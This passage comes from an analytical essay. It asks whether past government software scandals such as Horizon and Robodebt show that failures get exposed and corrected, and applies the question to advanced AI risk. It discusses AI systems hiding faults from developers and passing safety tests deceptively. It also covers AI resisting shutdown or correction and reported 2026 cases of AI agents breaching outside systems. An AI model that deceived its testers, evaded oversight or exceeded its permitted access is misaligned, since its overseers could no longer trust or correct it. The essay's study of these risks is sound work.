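Britain and Australia publish death statistics and government accounts. If a benefit system had killed a million people or bankrupted the state, the damage would appear in those figures even if nobody knew the cause. Ordinary software also had limited reach. Horizon could ruin the people who ran post office branches, but it could not bring down the country. An optimist can reasonably conclude that past failures of ordinary software, exposed or hidden, did not do harm on that scale.

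The argument is itself subject to survivorship bias, since people whose society had collapsed might not have survived to report it. This matters little for benefit and accounting software, because people in other countries would have witnessed a collapse, and there is no sign that one has happened.

The limit the argument sets is also very high, because a society can go on functioning through thousands of avoidable deaths or billions of pounds in wrongful debts. The argument also concerns only harm that has already appeared, so it sets no limit on harm still building up. Suppose that since 2010 a hospital program has given 100,000 patients a year slightly too much radiation, and that one in a hundred will develop cancer 20 years later. By 2026 nobody is ill yet, but the program has caused 16,000 future cancers.

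Surgeons face a similar problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have never seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend assuming that if something has not happened in n patients, its true probability could still be as high as 3/n, at the 95 per cent confidence level. This is because an event with probability p fails to happen n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n.

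If a country has run 1,000 large software systems without a catastrophe, each system's chance of producing one could be as high as 0.3 per cent. At that rate, the next 1,000 systems would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. But 0.3 per cent is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate could be far lower.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper limits to be conservative can backfire when they feed into later predictions or decisions. Assumptions meant to be neutral don't solve the problem, because different ones can lead to conflicting conclusions. If we treat every catastrophe rate between zero and one as equally likely at the start, 1,000 systems without a catastrophe imply a 50 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 1,000. The Jeffreys prior, another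 standard choice meant to be neutral, gives 29 per cent.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using all the information available. For ordinary benefit software, that includes knowing that a wrong payment formula has no obvious way to destroy a country, so both percentages are absurdly high. But this reassurance comes from knowing what the software can do, and the run of 1,000 systems adds little. A system with much greater reach, such as one that controlled payments for every bank and public body at once, would need its own assessment, because a clean record for programs that each served one agency would be weak evidence about it.

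### What a pessimist has to show

In May 2018 Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's health secretary, told Parliament about what seemed to be a perfect example of a hidden failure. He said that a faulty computer algorithm had gone unnoticed since 2009 and that an estimated 450,000 women in England aged 68 to 71 had not been invited to their final breast screening. The error might have shortened the lives of between 135 and 270 of them. Two days later, Cancer Research UK's *Breast screening error women need reassurance not misleading statistics* (2018) objected that the media were reporting this range as an established number of lives lost.

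Officials revised the number of women down to 174,000 in June and later to 122,000 (National Audit Office, 2019). The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that Hunt had acted on advice from people who did not fully understand what had happened. Since the late 1980s, the programme had given many women their last screening up to three years before they turned 71. A 2013 document said, apparently by mistake, that invitations should continue until 71, and hardly anyone had followed it. Officials investigating in 2018 treated it as the rule, even for women whose final screening was due before it was written.

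The Independent Breast Screening Review found that around 5,000 women had missed an invitation they were due, because of manual errors and a mismatch between an algorithm and the way clinics sent invitations. Digital Health's *Review into breast cancer screening problems uncovers IT challenges* reports a wider count of about 67,000 who may have missed their final screening. The first announcement, of 450,000, was therefore too high by a factor of between about seven and 90. The problem was real, but counting all 450,000 women as hidden harm would have greatly overstated it.

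A pessimist about software failures faces the same difficulty without even a first estimate. Some failures almost certainly remain hidden, given how long Capture went unnoticed, but there could be five more or five thousand. The claim that most failures stay hidden and the claim that most get corrected are both about the exposure rate, so each needs its own evidence, and a lack of evidence for one doesn't establish the other.

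If finding a failure makes it more likely that many others remain hidden, then a proper search that finds nothing must make that less likely. Some pessimists may treat both results as evidence of many hidden failures, taking an unsuccessful search as a sign of how well institutions hide things. But if no result could count against their belief, newly discovered failures don't support it either.

How much an unsuccessful search should count depends on how good it was. Suppose a pessimist thinks that 20 per cent of government systems contain a long-running failure and an optimist thinks that 2 per cent do. Auditors examine 40 systems at random, using a method that catches 80 per cent of such failures, and find none. On the pessimist's figure, the chance of this was:

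(1 − 0.2 × 0.8)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0009

On the optimist's figure, the chance of this result was 0.52, so the result favours the optimist by more than 500 to one. If the method catches only 5 per cent of failures, the two chances are 0.67 and 0.96, and the result barely favours either side. Ten years without a scandal gives the optimist about as little support as an audit using that weaker method, at least for failures whose victims are unlikely to complain.

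### What should change each side's mind

Some findings would bear on these claims far more than another famous scandal would.

| Finding | What it should change |
|---|---|
| A random audit finds failures, most of which outsiders had already exposed | Pessimists should accept that exposure is common |
| A random audit finds failures, few of which outsiders had exposed | Optimists should give up the claim that most get corrected, unless institutions were quietly correcting the rest |
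| Among failures found by audit, the exposed share rises steeply with total harm, even where the harm is slow or thinly spread | The claim about the worst failures becomes much stronger |
| Several thorough audits find hardly any failures | Pessimists should lower their estimate of the hidden remainder |
| Old records reveal a hidden failure that killed thousands | Optimists should trust size less as a route to exposure |
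| Authorities correct another well-known scandal | Confidence in correction after exposure should rise slightly, with little change to beliefs about hidden failures |

The discovery of another old failure means little unless we know how many systems the search covered. Ten failures in 12 systems would be alarming, but ten in 5,000 might be reassuring if the search was thorough.

Both sides would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. In the breast screening case, officials and reviewers reached very different totals for the same programme, largely because they disagreed about which women should have been invited.

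## What the scandals show about having few chances with advanced AI

Britain took 20 years to establish the truth about Horizon, but could still act on it because its courts, press and Parliament were still working. According to the few-chances premise, a serious failure with sufficiently advanced AI could leave nobody able to correct it. People who accept the premise and people who reject it can both cite Horizon and Robodebt, because the authorities did correct them but took years.

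### Why there might be few chances

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, states the premise bluntly. He argues in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that if people get the safety of superhuman AI wrong on the first try, they cannot learn from the mistake because they will be dead.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides the future into the time before an AI system could kill everyone if it tried and the time after. In the earlier period, AI systems also can't resist attempts to change their goals. Developers can test their safety methods only in that period, but the methods have to work later, when a system must never try to kill everyone. This would be true even if AI improved gradually, because a system can become that capable without any sudden jump.

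The book's online supplement, quoted in a discussion under Barak's *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares testing an AI before it has power to testing a would-be dictator. Suppose people want to know whether their colleague Bob would abuse absolute power, so they make him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and could still overpower him, so his colleagues learn little about what he would do with an army.

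Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more cautious. Carlsmith thinks a capable AI system seeking power would be more like an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads than like a bridge collapse, where the damage is limited and stays in one place. The system might copy itself and use each gain to make the next one easier. Engineers made aircraft and rockets safer partly by learning from crashes and explosions, but with such a system there would be much less room for error. He thinks people might well stop it in time, but he doesn't consider that guaranteed. His worst case includes both extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

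Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls the book's central thesis unproven. According to the review, Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question matters most for the comparison with scandals, because anything that goes wrong before then is a chance to learn.

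### Why there might be many

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in control. Organisations would let a system make important decisions only after it had worked reliably on less important ones. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

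Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI to detect deceit, and rely on defences outside the system, such as financial controls. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and keep functioning. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, American markets introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

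A circuit breaker limits the damage from a faulty trading program even if nobody ever identifies the fault. This kind of resilience matters for the survivorship objection because it can reduce the harm from failures that nobody exposes or corrects. If it works well enough, a society can survive many such failures.

But resilience takes money and effort. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments' record on resilience has been "underwhelming", and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended against cyberattacks. They also recall that in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. Their case for resilience therefore depends partly on governments doing work they have mostly put off.

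*AI as Normal Technology* doesn't claim to know what will follow the world it describes, and it rejects superintelligence, as people usually define it, as an incoherent idea. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't show that AI belongs in the same reference class as past technologies. Someone who puts advanced AI in the same class as Horizon will expect courts and journalists to eventually expose and correct its failures, but Horizon's history can't show that advanced AI belongs in that class.

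### Where the comparison breaks down

The Post Office and Fujitsu withheld Horizon's error records, and the Post Office's lawyers fought the claimants, but the software itself did nothing to conceal its faults. Its behaviour did not change when Jason Coyne, the sub-postmasters' expert, finally examined the evidence. In Robodebt, anyone with a recipient's payslips could redo the debt calculation.

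This step in the optimist's argument may fail for AI. Carlsmith points out that planes and nuclear plants can be dangerous but never try to look safer than they are. A sufficiently sophisticated AI system might try to look safer if passing a safety test helped it achieve its goals. He leaves open whether systems will behave this way in practice.

An optimist can reply that the Post Office also hid things as an adversary and still lost, but some people inside it knew of the faults it hid from outsiders and wrote them down. The known error log, the auditors' warnings and the internal emails all existed before anyone outside saw them. If an AI system concealed a fault from its own developers, there might be no insider to leak it and no memo for a court to demand. The best answer to this is Narayanan and Kapoor's point about looking inside the system, since nobody can inspect an executive's thoughts.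 How much that helps depends on whether developers can interpret what they find, and Carlsmith observes that their ability to train systems often far exceeds their understanding of how those systems work.

Concealment would lower the exposure rate, and a system that could stop people from switching it off or changing it would lower the correction rate. In the earlier example, with an exposure rate (d) of 1/3 and a correction rate (c) of 0.9, the authorities corrected 30 per cent of long-running failures. If concealment cuts d to 1/10, the share corrected falls to 9 per cent. If resistance cuts c to 0.3 and d stays at 1/3, it falls to 10 per cent. With both changes, it falls to 3 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that even imperfect concealment or resistance could make the record of past scandals a poor guide.

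Recovery also depends on how much time is available. Suppose outsiders have a 10 per cent chance each year of exposing a hidden failure. Over 20 years they would expose 88 per cent of such failures. If the damage became irreversible after two years, they would expose only 19 per cent in time. Horizon and Robodebt count as successes partly because neither country as a whole faced a deadline, although correction came too late for the victims who died waiting.

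A correction rate that is good enough for benefit scandals can also be too low for irreversible failures. Suppose outsiders expose 90 per cent of failures and the authorities correct 90 per cent of those, or 81 per cent of all failures. They would correct about eight out of ten benefit scandals, and the country would survive the other two. But if each of ten AI failures would be fatal unless corrected, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.81¹⁰, or 12 per cent. A fair objection is that the outcomes would not be independent, because people learn from each failure they catch. There may also be far fewer than ten such failures, or none.

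The way institutions behaved in the scandals is much more directly relevant to advanced AI. A company that depends on a profitable AI system might dismiss complaints, settle awkward cases and withhold records, as the Post Office did, even if the system concealed nothing.

### Whether weaker systems would fail visibly first

In the discussion under Barak's *A Non-Review*, one alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend) argues that we should expect plenty of warning, because weaker AI systems will misbehave before any system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm. Developers release a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and trusted with slightly more. For a catastrophe to come without warning, every earlier model would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks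 that if things go badly, people will have had many chances and missed them all.

Some arithmetic supports this confidence. If weaker systems make 50 attempts at something harmful and developers have an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each one, they will notice at least one 99.5 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But this holds only if the systems make those attempts. A system that acted only when it was sure to succeed would make none beforehand, so its record would look the same as a safe system's. Another participant in the discussion suggests that a system might take a poor chance if it expected more powerful AI to follow, and that the attempt would warn people.

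Carlsmith calls these early failures "warning shots" and expects to see some, because weaker systems are worse at predicting what people will catch. He expects fewer as systems get better at this, whether or not developers have solved the underlying problem. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it only to avoid lies that people would detect.

Testing can therefore create a survivorship problem of its own. Suppose developers produce 100 versions of a system, ten of which would do serious harm if they could get away with it. A test identifies eight of the ten, and the developers discard them. The harmful share falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent (two of the remaining 92), but both remaining harmful versions have passed the test, so repeating it will probably find nothing. The planes Abraham Wald most needed to examine had not come back, whereas the dangerous versions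 here are among the survivors and look safe.

Even a visible failure helps only if someone acts on it. The Post Office suppressed two outside warnings about Horizon, and the Dutch tax authority did not follow its own lawyer's advice on childcare benefits. Carlsmith draws a similar lesson from climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were reaching a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

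He also gives examples of strong responses. Nuclear accidents contributed to a large, perhaps harmful, reduction in the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs. Those accidents were sudden, and people could quickly see what had failed. An AI failure of that kind might well bring a rapid response, but one like Horizon, with scattered victims and a plausible denial, might not.

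### How long the AI incidents of 2026 stayed hidden

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how quickly people discover failures in current AI systems. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its systems had breached outside organisations during tests dating back to April. OpenAI learned in August that its system had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May.

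The longest gaps are about three, two and four months, but they end at different points. OpenAI's runs from the event to the company's own discovery, Anthropic's ends with a public disclosure, and Google's ends with a confirmation. Either Anthropic or Google may have known earlier.

An attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, came to light much faster. It took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. A technology company can recognise a break-in much more easily than a sub-postmaster can recognise that software caused an unexplained shortfall, which they might think was their own mistake.

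These delays are far shorter than the nearly ten years between Horizon's installation and the first press report. That supports the optimist, at least for intrusions that leave traces on someone else's computers. A delay of two months would matter far more if a system could do irreversible harm in a few weeks.

The incidents are also a selected sample, because people can list only those that someone found and made public. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites the Australian breach as an example of the risk of under-reporting, and warns that the European duty to report such incidents has important limitations. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it inherits the press's biases.

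A company that reviews its own test runs could calculate a breach rate, because it knows how many runs there were. Three breaches in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 0.3 per cent, and three in 100,000 would be 0.003 per cent. The true rate could be higher, since reviewers might miss some breaches. The company could estimate how many they miss by planting known examples among the records and checking how many the reviewers find, as software testers do with planted faults.

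### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Hidden software failures are missing from the record because outsiders haven't found them, though they still could. A catastrophe that killed everyone could never enter the record, because nobody would be left to record it. Any living historian would therefore find no such catastrophe in their own world's past, however common these catastrophes were across many worlds.

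*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate some risks because they can only look back on a past that humanity survived. In its model, a catastrophe can have a 50 per cent chance of occurring in some past period, and humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. On 1,000 planets like Earth, the catastrophe would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also survive on the 500 planets it missed, so 550 planets would have inhabitants. Only 50 of the 550, or 9.1 per cent, would have the catastrophe in their past, although it struck half of all the planets.

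Someone who estimated the risk from what the inhabitants can see would get 9.1 per cent, when the true figure is 50 per cent. The estimate is too low by a factor of:

(1 − P + PQ) / Q = 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5

The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve no confidence for events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They call the unobservable part of the past the anthropic shadow.

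They were writing mainly about natural hazards. If a 100-kilometre object had hit Earth in the last million years, nobody would be alive to find the crater. The bias affects hazards that could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors, are uncertain enough, and have frequencies estimated largely from Earth's own record. Other evidence can reduce the bias. Astronomers can count nearby asteroids, and in principle they could use craters on the Moon, where erosion is far weaker, although dating many of them is not yet practical.

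Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we could not discover such a catastrophe in our past but denies that this creates a bias like survivorship bias. Much of the wider dispute is about whether our survival counts as evidence. Suppose the risk of catastrophe, P, is either 0.5 or 0.05, Q is 0.1 in both cases, and we find no catastrophe in our past. The chance that we would both escape the catastrophe and be here to notice is 0.5 if the risk is high and 0.95 if it is low. By this calculation, the clean record favours the low risk by 1.9 to one.

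Someone who takes our survival as given will instead ask how common a clean record is among worlds with survivors. It is 0.5/0.55, or 91 per cent, if the risk is high and 0.95/0.955, or 99.5 per cent, if it is low, so a clean record favours the low risk by only about 1.1 to one. If Q were zero, every surviving world would have a clean record, so the record would favour neither risk level. Without taking survival as given, the ratio would still be 1.9 to one.

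There is a good case for counting survival as evidence, because a dangerous world is less likely to have anyone in it. Critics also object that the anthropic shadow appears only if people make particular assumptions about which observers they might have been. Wald did not have this problem, because he would have been in New York whether or not any given plane returned.

The dispute has little effect on what Horizon and Robodebt can show, because neither could have killed everyone who might have reported it. It also matters less for AI than it may seem. Even if humanity's survival so far counts as evidence, it is mostly evidence about systems from the time Yudkowsky and Soares call "before", which almost certainly lacked the ability to destroy humanity. The 2010 argument would also not fully cover the outcome that worries Carlsmith, because people who permanently lost control to AI could survive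 and document the failure in detail, even though they could not correct it.
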